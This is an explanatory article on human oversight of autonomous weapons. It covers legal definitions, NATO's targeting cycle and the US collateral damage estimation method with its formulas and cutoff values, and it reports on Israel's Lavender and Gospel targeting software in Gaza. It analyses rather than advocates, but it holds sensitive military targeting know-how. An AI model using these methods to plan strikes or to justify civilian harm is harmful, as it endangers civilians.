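# Human oversight of autonomous weapons: what observers can check and how civilian harm is accepted

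## What is an autonomous weapon, and where do people decide in an attack?

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. It uses sensor data and a target description that people prepared beforehand, such as the radar signal of a certain type of air defence battery. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the operator may therefore not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where. Many military drones are not autonomous weapons, because a remote pilot makes every decision about targets. Some autonomous weapons contain no artificial intelligence.

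Autonomous weapons were in use before the debate about them began. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy developed against incoming missiles and aircraft, entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. It searches for targets, tracks them, fires and checks the result without operator input during the engagement. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that armed forces have so far used such systems mainly against missiles and aircraft, in places with few civilians. He expects machine learning to widen the range of both targets and places.

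Governments have discussed rules on autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In November 2026 they gave the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the expert group) two more years to develop an instrument. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), they did not give it a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

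### Three definitions

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, dated January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" with no further action from an operator. To engage a target is to attack it. The definition includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, as long as they can attack without waiting for the operator. The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. In the annotated text published by CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, it also covers guided munitions that can select targets automatically. Sari still uses the 2023 version, as do Lundgren and Wood (2026) in their November 2026 draft, *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

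The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, similarly defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages one or more targets without human intervention.

The expert group added the verb "identify" and a reference to loss of life. The wording it adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026, as Lundgren and Wood quote it, describes a system capable of performing all three tasks "in a way that results in loss of life", with no intervention from the human operating it. A few hours before adoption, the group's chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, put its understanding of that paragraph on record. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, he said that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, and that neither the purpose of the design nor the weapon's primary function matters.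 Lundgren and Wood think this is too broad, because even a system that shoots only at missiles is capable of killing people if debris falls on a town. The ICRC (2026), by contrast, had urged governments in August not to weaken or narrow the draft paragraph.

The distinction between choosing a target and choosing a category of targets matters more. Under the draft of June 2026, a weapon falls outside the definition if the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined the specific target or group of targets. In den Bosch gave the example of a particular enemy formation that the personnel have identified. If the people planning or carrying out the attack name only a class of objects and the system determines which ones to attack, the weapon still falls within the definition. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) already contained the same principle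 that a weapon is not excluded from the definition just because an operator sets the parameters of the target.

Which weapons count as autonomous depends on the definition. Lundgren and Wood recall that the British Ministry of Defence once reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to say it had no fully autonomous weapons. They argue that landmines and missile interceptors that have existed for decades qualify under the American definition. Sari excludes landmines because a mine reacts to a footstep or a vehicle without making any comparison. A government's statement that it has no autonomous weapons is therefore not very informative unless the government specifies its definition.

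### What it means to select a target

All three definitions use the word "select", and Sari finds no account of it that everyone accepts. In 2015 the ICRC included searching for, identifying and tracking a target in selecting it, but ten years later it proposed that the expert group list identification separately. Sari observes that in ordinary English, to select is to choose among alternatives by some criterion. If an operator sends a weapon to find enemy rocket launchers in a valley, the operator has chosen the category and the weapon chooses the launcher. If "select" covers both choices, selection is only partly automatic even in an autonomous weapon. If it covers only the weapon's choice, the definitions leave out the human decision that made the attack possible.

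The meaning of "identify" is just as unsettled. Sari finds five uses of it in the expert group's debates. The main one is matching an object against a stored profile. The word can also mean detecting that something is there, or recognising a particular target that a commander has already chosen. Some delegations have used it for drawing up the profile before launch, and others for the legal judgement that an object is a lawful target. Software can match a sensor reading against a profile, but a legal judgement is a different sort of task, so a delegation that understands "identify" in the legal sense is agreeing to much more than one that takes it to mean "match".

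The three-verb formula also has a loophole. Because "and" joins the verbs, a system counts only if it performs all three functions by itself. Critics in the expert group objected that a system would fall outside the definition if a person merely rubber-stamped its proposals. Sari agrees, and proposes going back to two verbs and reading "select" broadly enough to include identification. He would also ask which tasks people perform before activation and which they hand to the machine, a question that applies to any system, whatever its owner calls it.

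### Software that proposes targets

A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets but has no physical effect of its own. At least one person then decides whether to attack. Israel's Habsora ("the Gospel") is an example. According to press reports cited by Sari, it cross-references telephone, imagery and location data, for instance to check that a flagged telephone number is at a certain address, and passes the suggested target to an analyst.

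The IAI Harpy is an autonomous weapon. It is an Israeli loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and destroys itself when it hits its target. Its operators define an area and launch it there. The Harpy then searches for radar emissions, compares them with a library of known hostile signals and attacks a match without further human confirmation.

The two differ greatly on paper, but much less when approval takes seconds. An analyst with an hour can ask how old the telephone record is and who else lives at the address, but one with a few seconds has to accept or refuse based on little besides the software's output. On a narrow reading of the three verbs, a Harpy might no longer be autonomous if an operator had to press a button within three seconds of each match, with nothing to look at except the match. The software would still have found the target and supplied the only reason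 for attacking it. A crew that studied the area for a day before launching an ordinary Harpy could well have exercised more judgement than the operator with the button.

### The targeting cycle

Armed forces divide the decision to attack among many people. The targeting cycle is the series of steps from setting aims and finding a target to approving, carrying out and assessing an attack. The table follows Sari's account of NATO's 2021 doctrine for planned attacks, which NATO calls deliberate targeting.

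| Step | Who acts | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | North Atlantic Council and joint force commander | Which kinds of target may enter the process, and which places and objects belong on the No-Strike List |
| Discovery and development | Nations, component commands (air, land, sea) and their analysts | Whether an object deserves a place on the Candidate Target List |
| Quality control | Intelligence reviewers | Whether the information is accurate and current, and its sources credible |
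| Validation | Reviewers applying the law and the rules of engagement | Whether the target is a lawful military objective |
| Nomination and planning | Targeting staff | Which targets come first, which weapon suits them, and how much civilian harm to expect |
| Approval | Joint force commander | Which targets go on the final list, the Joint Prioritized Target List |
| Execution | Tactical operators | Whether the object in front of them really is the approved target |
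| Assessment | Operators and analysts | What the attack did |

The collateral damage estimate is the forecast of civilian harm made during planning. Some targets appear too late for the full planning process. In these cases, called dynamic targeting, staff apply the same criteria in a shortened process, and a commander with the authority to engage approves the particular target. When troops are already in combat, the people who fire can make the choice entirely on their own.

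Sari expects autonomous weapons to take over tasks near the end of the cycle. A weapon in flight has far less computing power and data than a headquarters, and current software cannot reliably judge whether an informant is credible. People therefore still choose the category of target, the profile, the search area, the weapon and the moment of release. During flight, a person can confirm or call off an attack only if the weapon has a working link to its operator and its design allows for such an order. With the Harpy, people decided that it could attack radars of a certain type, but nobody decides whether it attacks a particular radar at a particular place and time.

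Three common phrases describe a person's role in an attack. With a human "in the loop", the system waits for approval before each attack. With a human "on the loop", it attacks by itself while someone watches and can halt it. With a human "out of the loop", nobody can approve or halt the attack once the weapon is active. The American definition of an autonomous weapon covers both "on the loop" and "out of the loop" systems. The phrases are useful but imprecise, because they don't specify how long the person has to decide or what information is on the screen. Governments also disagree about how much human involvement they must ensure. Türkiye stated for the record in September 2026 that the expert group's references to control should not be read as requiring constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use.

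### The legal rules that every attack must meet

International humanitarian law, the body of law that governs conduct in war, already applies to autonomous weapons. Three of its rules matter most here.

- **Distinction:** attackers may direct force only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting.
- **Proportionality:** an attack is unlawful if the civilian harm that the attacker expects is excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated.
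- **Precautions:** those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and to reduce harm to civilians.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that distinction limits when, where and how armed forces may use autonomous weapons, but cannot support a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones. The duty to verify targets is harder to apply to these weapons. The ICRC, as Sari reads it, expects the operator to complete verification before launch. Sari replies that the duty concerns the particular object under attack. Agreeing that rocket launchers are military objectives does not settle whether the object a sensor has detected is a launcher or a lorry. On his view, verification is incomplete until the weapon has found its target. So is the proportionality judgement, because an attacker can weigh civilian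 harm only against the value of a verified military target. If he is right, part of the legal assessment takes place after launch, when there may be no person acting.

### What is in use

AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (September 2026) reported that countries were already developing and using weapons that can select and attack targets. The best-documented systems fall along a range, according to how much of the target selection people do. At one end, a guided bomb selects nothing and flies to coordinates that a person entered. When a pilot fires an anti-radiation missile at a known radar, the pilot picks the target and the missile homes in on the radar's signal. Other missiles lock on only after launch, usually to the target the operator intended. With the Harpy, which is near the other end, people pick the area and the type of target, and the weapon picks the individual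 object. A missile that locks on after launch comes close to this if its operator lets it attack any target of a given class within a search area. Phalanx also belongs near this end, although the United Kingdom argued in 2018 that such a system detects targets by parameters that people set and does not select them by its own reasoning.

There is little evidence for anything beyond this. Commentators most often cite the Kargu-2, a Turkish-made loitering munition. A United Nations Panel of Experts reported its use against retreating forces in Libya in March 2020 and said it had a true "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari replies that the Panel's account, even taken at face value, does not establish that the weapon developed, checked and validated its own targets. That is a good reason to doubt that a machine ran the whole targeting cycle, but the attack could still have been autonomous.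 A weapon that found and struck people by matching them against a profile would meet all three definitions even if humans had done everything up to the launch.

In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement by Human Rights Watch and two other campaigning organisations, Carolyn Horn of Amnesty International refers to growing reports that armed forces are testing, integrating and deploying autonomous weapons. She may well be right about the trend, but Anews notes that public information does not always establish how far humans were involved in a given attack. For example, a video of a drone hitting a vehicle looks the same whether a pilot steered the drone to the end or software took over for the last kilometre.

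### Who could check from outside

An observer here is a person or body that checks an operation from outside the team that plans or launches the strike. Three things make an observer independent. The first is a separate chain of command, because an officer whose career depends on the commander has reason not to contradict him. The second is access to the data, which for an autonomous weapon means the target profile, the sensor record and the intelligence behind the mission. The third is the power to delay or stop an attack, because without it even a correct objection may not protect the people near the target.

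Few of the people in the cycle meet all of these tests. An operator on the loop can halt an attack and may have good data, but is a member of the strike team. The reviewers who validate a target can keep it off the list, though they work within the same military operation. The Panel of Experts on Libya belonged to none of the armies in that war, but it had no power over any strike, and its report came a year after the events and did not establish what the Kargu-2's software had done.

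The agreed texts do little to provide for an independent observer. In den Bosch summarised the expert group's elements for the CCW's preparatory committee in September 2026, in a session recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. His list covers the definition, existing law, human judgement and control, reducing risk over a weapon's life, and responsibility and accountability. Neither his list nor NATO's cycle, as Sari describes it, includes a post of independent observer, and the duty to verify targets falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". An armed force could create such a post in its own doctrine, but it would then have to decide how much of the data the observer may see and whether a commander may overrule an order to wait.

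## How do armed forces decide how much civilian harm to accept?

No treaty fixes the number of civilians that an attack may kill. The law of war leaves commanders to judge each attack, and some armed forces use approval limits and forecasts of civilian harm to guide that judgement. The American system is unusually well documented.

### The proportionality rule

Additional Protocol I, which states added to the Geneva Conventions in 1977, sets out the proportionality rule in two articles. Article 51 bans excessive civilian harm and requires the military advantage weighed against it to be "concrete and direct". The harm includes deaths, injuries, damage to civilian objects, or any combination. Under Article 57, people who plan or decide on an attack must not launch it if they expect excessive harm, and must call it off if they later learn that the harm would be excessive. Breeze (2023), in *Written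 evidence submitted to UK Parliament Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee*, describes these duties as customary law, which also binds states outside the protocol. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but its armed forces apply nearly the same test.

The rule concerns expected harm, so an attack that hurts nobody can still be unlawful, and one that kills many people can be lawful if nobody could have expected them to be there. Expected and actual harm differed greatly in a strike in west Mosul, Iraq, on 17 March 2017. According to the American military's report, as described in the trade publication Defense Daily, a bomb aimed at two snipers also set off explosives that Islamic State had planted in the building, and more than 100 civilians died. The general who approved the strike did not know they were inside, and the investigating officer concluded that the general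 would have refused if he had known.

That doesn't settle whether he should have known. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days, and accounts conflict on what the military knew beforehand about the risk to civilians. The rule would not protect civilians if an attacker could escape it by not looking. Lawyers therefore usually ask what a "reasonable commander", meaning a competent one making sensible use of the information available at the time, would have expected and decided. A commander's sincere belief is not enough, but he is not judged on information that emerged only afterwards.

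The duty to take precautions determines how hard a commander must look for possible civilian harm. According to Breeze, a precaution is "feasible" if it is practically possible in the circumstances, and the law sets no minimum quality for the intelligence. She argues that the duty has become more demanding as sensors have improved, because states must use all the information available to them. Even with the same information, two reasonable commanders may disagree about how much harm is acceptable, since there is no common unit for comparing a destroyed rocket launcher with a dead family. Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield*, written by people who have served in military operations, accepts that how people weigh the two reflects their own perspective.

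### The American method, level by level

Armed forces have to forecast civilian harm before they can weigh it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out how American analysts did this. The 2009 edition has the same basic structure of five levels, and a later, classified edition has replaced the 2015 one. A commander has usually set some limits before an analyst starts work. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) places restrictions on collateral damage in the first phase of NATO's targeting cycle, along with the commander's objectives.

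The method is based on five questions. Has someone positively identified the target? Are civilians or protected objects within reach of the weapon's effects? Could a different weapon, or a different way of using the same one, spare them and still achieve the attack's objective? If not, how many casualties will the attack cause? Is the harm excessive, and must a higher commander make the decision?

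Much of the work consists of drawing circles on an image of the target area. Each weapon has a collateral effects radius, the distance at which the risk to civilians falls below a set threshold. It includes the reach of the blast or fragments and an allowance for error. Delivery error is how far the weapon may land from the aimpoint, and target location error is how far the recorded position may be from the true one. Analysts express each as the radius that contains 90 per cent of cases, and combine them like this:

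total error = √(delivery error² + target location error²)

For example, if the errors were 6 and 8 metres, the total would be 10 metres. The analyst draws the circle around the aimpoint or the outline of the target. If no civilian object lies inside it, the estimate is "low" and the analyst can normally stop there. If one does, the analyst moves to the next level and tries to narrow the choice to weapons with a smaller circle.

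At **Level 1**, the analyst first confirms that others have identified the target and that it is a valid military target under the rules of engagement, and stops if either confirmation is missing. The analyst then checks whether civilians also use the target, and whether hitting it or something nearby could release toxic chemicals or cause a flood. The circle at this level is large enough for almost any non-nuclear weapon in the American inventory, so a low estimate leaves the commander free to use nearly all of them. If the only imagery is more than 90 days old, the analyst must tell the commander about the added risk. In 2009, the Joint Chiefs of Staff allowed 180 days if nothing suggested the area had changed. Either period is long in a city where people are fleeing between districts.

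Level 2 applies only to precision-guided weapons and uses the largest radius in that class. At Level 3, the analyst chooses a particular warhead, fuze and delivery method. The threshold for the first three levels is a less than 10 per cent chance that an unprotected person standing in the open will be seriously wounded. Someone just outside the circle is at lower risk but could still be seriously wounded.

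**Level 4** is based on the assumption that civilians are indoors. Bombs generally have to explode inside the target building or below ground, so that walls or earth absorb the fragments. The threshold changes from wounds to structural damage, because people in buildings are mostly killed or injured when the building collapses. The Joint Chiefs of Staff exclude cluster munitions at this level and strongly discourage unguided bombs.

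Analysts can reduce the expected harm by delaying the fuze, detonating the weapon in the air, changing its direction of approach, relying on walls or terrain to shield civilians, or moving the aimpoint. But an air burst, while it does less damage to buildings, sends more fragments at people in the open, and a buried bomb throws up debris. Restrictions on weapon, fuze and approach also make the attack more likely to fail or expose the crew to enemy fire, so the commander has to weigh the risks to civilians, the mission and friendly forces against each other.

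**Level 5** produces a number of casualties. For each civilian building or outdoor area within the circle, the analyst calculates:

casualty estimate = (affected area ÷ 1,000) × population density × casualty factor

The area is in square feet and includes every floor of a building. The density comes from a table of typical occupancy for houses, schools, shops and so on, with separate figures for day, night and special events. Analysts can replace these figures with better local information. The casualty factor is either 1 (for people outdoors) or 0.25 (for buildings that only the outer half of the circle touches). The analyst adds the results and any known involuntary human shields, then rounds up.

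The total is then compared with the cutoff value, the number above which a strike needs approval from a higher authority. If the daytime estimate is within the cutoff but the night-time estimate is above it, the strike can go ahead with the restriction "Day attack only". If every estimate is above it, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless they have delegated it. A former official described such tiers to BuzzFeed News for *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill In Syria*, saying that the number of expected civilian casualties determines which level of commander must approve a strike. The glossary of the 2015 instruction counts the injured as casualties, so an estimate of ten casualties does not necessarily mean ten deaths, although journalists usually describe the cutoff as a number of deaths.

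Many attacks do not go through the whole process. When a target appears suddenly, a forward observer or aircrew may make a "field" estimate, usually by word of mouth. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a degraded form of estimate that carries more risk. Attacks with tank guns, machine guns and most aircraft cannon require no estimate, and the method does not restrict self-defence. No one may delay fire on a lawful target solely because of an estimate. CICDE (2014), the French armed forces' joint doctrine centre, similarly presents the method as an aid to decisions "rather than a restrictive framework".

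### An invented example

Suppose a commander wants to destroy a military vehicle parked in a town square. The numbers in this example are invented. Assume a cutoff of 10, flat ground, civilians spread evenly, and a casualty factor of 1, which means everyone inside the circle counts as a casualty.

A weapon with an effect radius of 30 metres covers π × 30², or about 2,827 square metres. If there are 10 civilians per 1,000 square metres, the estimate is about 28. With a radius of 15 metres, the area is about 707 square metres and the estimate is about 7. Only the first strike has to go to a higher authority. (Under the American rule of rounding up, the figures would be 29 and 8.)

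| Time | Civilians per 1,000 m² | Estimate, 30 m radius | Estimate, 15 m radius | Who needs higher approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary afternoon | 10 | about 28 | about 7 | Only the larger weapon |
| Night | 3 | about 8 | about 2 | Neither |
| Market day | 20 | about 57 | about 14 | Both |

Halving the radius cuts the estimate to a quarter, because area grows with the square of the radius. The estimate rises in proportion to the density, which is often the least certain input. The estimate passes the cutoff at about 3.5 people per 1,000 square metres with the larger weapon and about 14 with the smaller one. A planner who wants to avoid a referral can choose a smaller weapon, wait for a different time or find out more about who is in the square. The planner could also just pick a lower density from the table, and the result would look the same on the form.

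The estimate also depends on how civilians are sheltered. If the same civilians were in many small buildings, the casualty factor would be 1 near the centre and 0.25 in the outer half of the radius, and the estimate for the larger weapon would fall from 28 to about 12. It would rise again if the buildings had several floors.

The commander has to judge whether each of these attacks is legally proportionate, whether the expected casualties are above or below the cutoff. A strike expected to cause seven casualties needs no higher approval, but it may still be excessive if the vehicle is a lone supply truck. Twenty-eight expected casualties may be lawful if the vehicle is about to launch a missile at a city.

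The table also shows why timing matters for an autonomous weapon. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call estimates "perishable", and an analyst needs to know where the circle will be and at what hour. When a weapon picks its target after launch, staff must either make an estimate for every place it might strike or leave part of the estimate to the weapon.

### What the estimate leaves out

The largest omission from the harm forecast is the possibility that the target has been misidentified. The Joint Chiefs of Staff report in a footnote to the 2015 instruction that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentification. The analyst only confirms that someone else has identified the target. If that person chose the wrong house, even a careful analyst will forecast harm to the neighbours and treat the people inside as the enemy.

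A more accurate estimate of the blast radius would not prevent deaths caused by mistaking a person's identity. Breeze gives an example from Takhar, Afghanistan, in 2010. American analysts were tracking a phone that they believed belonged to Mohammed Amin, the Taliban's shadow governor of the province. They thought he was using the alias Zabet Amanullah. The strike hit a convoy campaigning for a parliamentary election, and the man carrying the phone was really called Zabet Amanullah. The district governor said ten people had died. The NATO-led force insisted that it had hit the right man, but according to Breeze, everyone who investigated the case and knew those involved concluded that somebody had confused two people.

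The estimate also leaves out people whose presence the analyst cannot predict, such as pedestrians and passing cars. During the Kosovo war, a NATO aircrew bombed a passenger train as it crossed the Grdelica bridge. Even when surveillance of daily routines shows that a street fills up at school closing time, analysts cannot know who will enter it while a missile is in flight.

The method also assumes that weapons work as designed and that crews deliver them as planned. It does not account for secondary explosions, which made the Mosul strike so deadly. Flat, open or hard ground can extend the danger beyond the published radius. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also acknowledge that nobody had characterised the effects of debris thrown by a blast, although operations had shown it to be a significant hazard.

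Later deaths are even harder to include. Specialists can add forecasts for a toxic cloud, contaminated water or a broken dam. Power lines that serve civilians count as protected objects, so an analyst has to note possible damage to them. But the casualty worksheet has no line for patients who die a week later because their hospital has lost electricity, or for people who fall ill after a water pump stops. A commander who relies only on the casualty estimate will therefore count these harms as zero. They are difficult to forecast for a single strike because they depend on repairs, fuel and the rest of the war.

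### How estimates compare with actual deaths

There is little public evidence on how accurate the estimates are. Marc Garlasco, who selected targets for the Pentagon in 2003 and later investigated airstrikes for the United Nations, told Defense Daily that in more than 20 years of work on the subject he had not seen the Pentagon compare predicted and actual civilian casualties. He said American forces stopped investigating on the ground in Afghanistan in 2015. He also said planners used old census figures for Iraq in 2003, so their forecasts relied on a biased population count.

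Larry Lewis, who helped write a 2010 study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, said that analysts see differences between predicted and actual harm. A Pentagon spokesman replied that statistics on a single estimation tool were generally impractical, because enemy conduct and each operation's circumstances also affect the result. Lewis disagreed, and his position is more convincing. Isolating one tool's effect may be difficult, but the Pentagon could still record the harm predicted for each strike, investigate the actual harm at a sample of sites and publish the difference.

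Official death counts cannot replace that comparison. Crawford (2016) noted that after about 7,400 airstrikes in Iraq and Syria, the United States had acknowledged a reported 15 civilian deaths, or about one for every 490 strikes. Others disputed the figure. Even an accurate total would not show which estimates were wrong, because an overestimate at one site could cancel out an underestimate at another.

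The Mosul strike allows one comparison between forecast and outcome. It led to over 100 deaths, and the approving officer had expected nothing of the kind. The strike shows how badly a forecast can fail, but it was chosen because it was a disaster, so it doesn't show the average error. The errors may go in both directions. A second Defense Daily article reports the argument that better calibration would give commanders more freedom where the method overstates the danger and would correct the estimates where it understates casualties.

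### Where cutoff values came from

Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who ran a Predator drone cell in 2001, traces the cutoff to the first day of the war in Afghanistan. He told Defense Daily that on 7 October 2001 his team watched the Taliban leader Mullah Omar walk to his car. A military lawyer in Florida refused permission to fire because nobody could prove that the four people around Omar were not civilians, and Omar drove away. Several months later, US Central Command held a conference to agree on limits in advance, so that a commander whose limit was six could strike a target with four people nearby without another argument.

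Gersten believes that drones made the numbers necessary. Before drones, the commander or the pilot usually made the judgement alone. With drones, lawyers and senior officers could watch the same scene on live video and had time to object.

The limit during the 2003 invasion of Iraq was 30. The term "non-combatant cutoff value" was in use by 2011, and values later varied by target and country. Gersten said the value was 30 for Osama bin Laden and usually zero for a low-level commander. McDonell (2017) reported a value of zero for Afghanistan, where civilian deaths damaged American relations with the government. He said the United States weighed civilian deaths differently in Iraq and Syria because it considered Islamic State a greater threat.

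In those two countries, the value was zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration. Defense Daily dates the relaxation of the rules to the end of 2016, but Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) had already reported greater tolerance that April. There were exceptions before any general change. Gersten, by then a deputy commander in the campaign against Islamic State, sometimes telephoned for permission to use a value of 14 or 15 for a particular strike.

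The Pentagon removed cutoff values from its doctrine in 2018. Its spokesman said they were neither "effective or useful". While Lloyd Austin was Defense Secretary, officials and campaigners discussed whether to restore them or find a substitute without numbers. Garlasco said that wider efforts to reduce civilian harm, including specialist teams, had already replaced them. Outsiders cannot easily confirm current practice because the edition of the method that dropped the cutoff is classified. Under the 2015 edition, the rules of engagement for each operation contained the actual numbers, so a commander could in principle still receive a numerical limit that way.

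### A ceiling or an allowance?

The main criticism of cutoff values is that they lead commanders to treat a maximum as an allowance. McDonell describes the cutoff as a limit on how many innocent people each command "is authorized to kill", which oversimplifies the 2015 rules, because a strike below the cutoff must still be proportionate. In practice, however, a staff officer under pressure may stop asking whether four deaths are excessive once the form shows a limit of six. Gersten's account of the Central Command conference supports this worry, since he says the number was meant to let commanders tell the lawyers to stand down.

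Some military critics object for the opposite reason. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argued that a value of zero goes far beyond what the law requires and prolongs wars, which gives a group such as Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Gersten doubted that any number fixed in advance could suit decisions made in seconds. Garlasco objected that there is little point in comparing a forecast with a limit if nobody has tested the forecast.

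Defenders of the cutoff reply that it makes commanders discuss how much civilian harm is acceptable. Sarah Holewinski, of Human Rights Watch, said that without a cutoff or something like it, no mechanism makes them do so. Chris Woods, director of the monitoring group Airwars, thought this especially important for air forces, whose crews and commanders seldom meet the people on the ground. He said there was strong evidence that lower cutoffs lead to better outcomes for civilians. The Defense Daily article does not give the data behind that claim. A simple comparison of outcomes under low and high cutoffs could mislead, because commanders may set low ones in quiet areas and high ones for battles in crowded cities, where more civilians would die under any rule.

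There is some evidence against relying on higher approval. Gersten said that when he asked Austin, then head of Central Command, for a higher value, Austin told him "100 times out of 100" to do as he thought best. If no request was ever refused, the review may have been a formality. It might still have led officers to drop weak proposals because they did not want to wake a general, but nobody has counted the requests they never made. A partly declassified American report, summarised in The Cipher Brief's *After Israel’s Retaliation Against Iran, What Comes Next?*, also found that delegating strike authority was not a major factor in the rise in civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria. That finding used data on confirmed casualties from 2015 to 2017, so it depends on the accuracy of the military's count.

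Whether a cutoff restrains anyone therefore depends on how staff treat strikes on each side of it. Strikes below it still need a real proportionality judgement, and strikes above it need a reviewer with the time, information and willingness to say no. The same applies to the limits that journalists have reported in Gaza. A number alone does not show whether either check took place. To find out, an observer would need the estimate for each strike, the reasons for approving it and a record of refused strikes.

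## What happened to those limits in Gaza when software proposed the targets?

No strike-by-strike record of that kind is public for Gaza, so outsiders rely on anonymous officers, some military orders that journalists have seen, and the Israeli military's own statements. The officers and the military both accept that Israel changed its strike rules in October 2023, but they disagree about what the software did and how carefully anyone checked it.

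### What the three tools do

According to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the news site Local Call, the Lavender system gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The army fed it data about known members, and it looks for the same features in everyone else. Three people familiar with the system told the Washington Post, as The Jerusalem Post relayed, that a score could rise if someone shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changed address and phone number. People who have fled their homes in a war also change addresses and phone numbers. Officers choose the score at which a person becomes a potential target.

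The Gospel (Habsora) marks buildings and structures. According to Ynetnews, it recommends tunnels, rockets and other infrastructure as targets. Analysts review these recommendations, and senior officers approve them for the target database. Aviv Kochavi, a former military chief, said it produced 100 targets in one day in May 2021, compared with 50 a year in Gaza before. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that he was comparing rates of target production, not airstrikes.

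A third tool, called "Where's Daddy?", tracks marked people and alerts an officer when one of them enters the family home.

IEMed (2025), a Mediterranean policy institute, classes the Israeli systems as decision-support systems. They do not fire weapons, and a person had to approve each strike. The dispute is over what that approval involved.

### What the officers said

+972 Magazine based its account on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with these systems. *‘The machine did it coldly’* (McKernan and Davies, 2024), published in the Guardian the same day, relied on the same six officers, so it does not independently confirm their claims.

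The best-known figure is the 37,000 people the machine marked. A senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said this was the peak and that the number changed with the threshold. On days when the army ran short of targets, officers attacked at a lower threshold. B. said that when they defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the machine began to mark police officers and civil defence workers.

The error rate of about 10 per cent comes from a check roughly two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff examined a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected, and judged that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. Lavender had been an auxiliary tool until then, but after the check the army let officers adopt its lists without looking at the underlying intelligence.

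B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, making sure it was a man, before a check of collateral damage. Listening to a voice can reveal that the software has marked a woman by mistake, but not that a militant has given his phone to his brother or son, which B. said was the most common kind of error.

Two officers said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. It had previously allowed none for targets of that rank. It accepted more than 100 for each of a few senior commanders. One officer put the figure at about 300 for the strike on Ayman Nofal, who commanded Hamas's Central Gaza Brigade. A resident recalled about 50 bodies on the first day and more dead and injured people being pulled out over the next five days.

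The officers' accounts differ on timing. One, called E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. Another said the whole Lavender list went into the tracking tools a few weeks later, after ground troops had entered Gaza. If E. is right, much of that bombing happened before the army approved the lists wholesale, and Lavender accounts for less of the early death toll than the headline figures suggest.

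### The strike rules

*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) drew on a much broader set of sources. Kingsley and his New York Times colleagues interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped to vet, approve or strike targets, and checked the orders with officers who knew their content.

| Date | Rule |
|---|---|
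| Earlier wars in Gaza | Officers often had to expect no civilian deaths. They could sometimes risk up to five, and rarely ten or more |
| 7 October 2023, 1 p.m. | Mid-ranking officers may risk up to 20 civilians per strike, even for the lowest-ranking fighters |
| 8 October | All strikes together may endanger up to 500 civilians a day |
| 10 October | The army removes the daily limit |
| 5 November | Officers need special permission to endanger more than 10 civilians when the target is a low-ranking militant who poses no imminent threat to Israeli infantry |
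| Late January 2024 | The need for permission covers nearly all such strikes, except those on the most senior commanders |

Like the American cutoff, the figure of 20 determined who could approve a strike. Israel had used such levels before, but on 7 October it made the highest one the standard. In October 2023, the monitoring group Airwars documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times as many as in any comparable period it had recorded anywhere.

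A limit also depends on the count that officers compare with it. Seventeen soldiers and officials told Kingsley's team that the army routinely used a simple model. It divided Gaza into 620 sectors, compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each with pre-war levels, and assumed that every building had emptied at the same rate as its sector:

expected occupants = pre-war residents × share of the sector's residents still present

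On 16 November 2023, a strike aimed at a tunnel hit the Malaka family's house in Gaza City. Sixteen people had lived there before the war. If a fifth of the neighbourhood had stayed (an invented figure), the model would have predicted about three occupants. Two surviving brothers counted 52 people there, as relatives had moved in, and said at least 42 died. A limit of 20 cannot stop a strike when the estimate is three. Senior American officers warned their Israeli counterparts about the model from that November. Eleven officers involved in choosing targets said the army rarely tried to count the dead afterwards, so it had almost no way to test the model.

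Kingsley also found that checks on identity varied. Some officers confirmed that a man was a militant only after hearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units, being listed by Lavender was enough. This supports +972 Magazine's account for some units, although some of the three may also be among the magazine's six sources.

### The Israeli military's replies

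In a statement to the Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict who is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups, and said it was not a list of people the army may attack. The IDF also told +972 Magazine that no such kill list existed.

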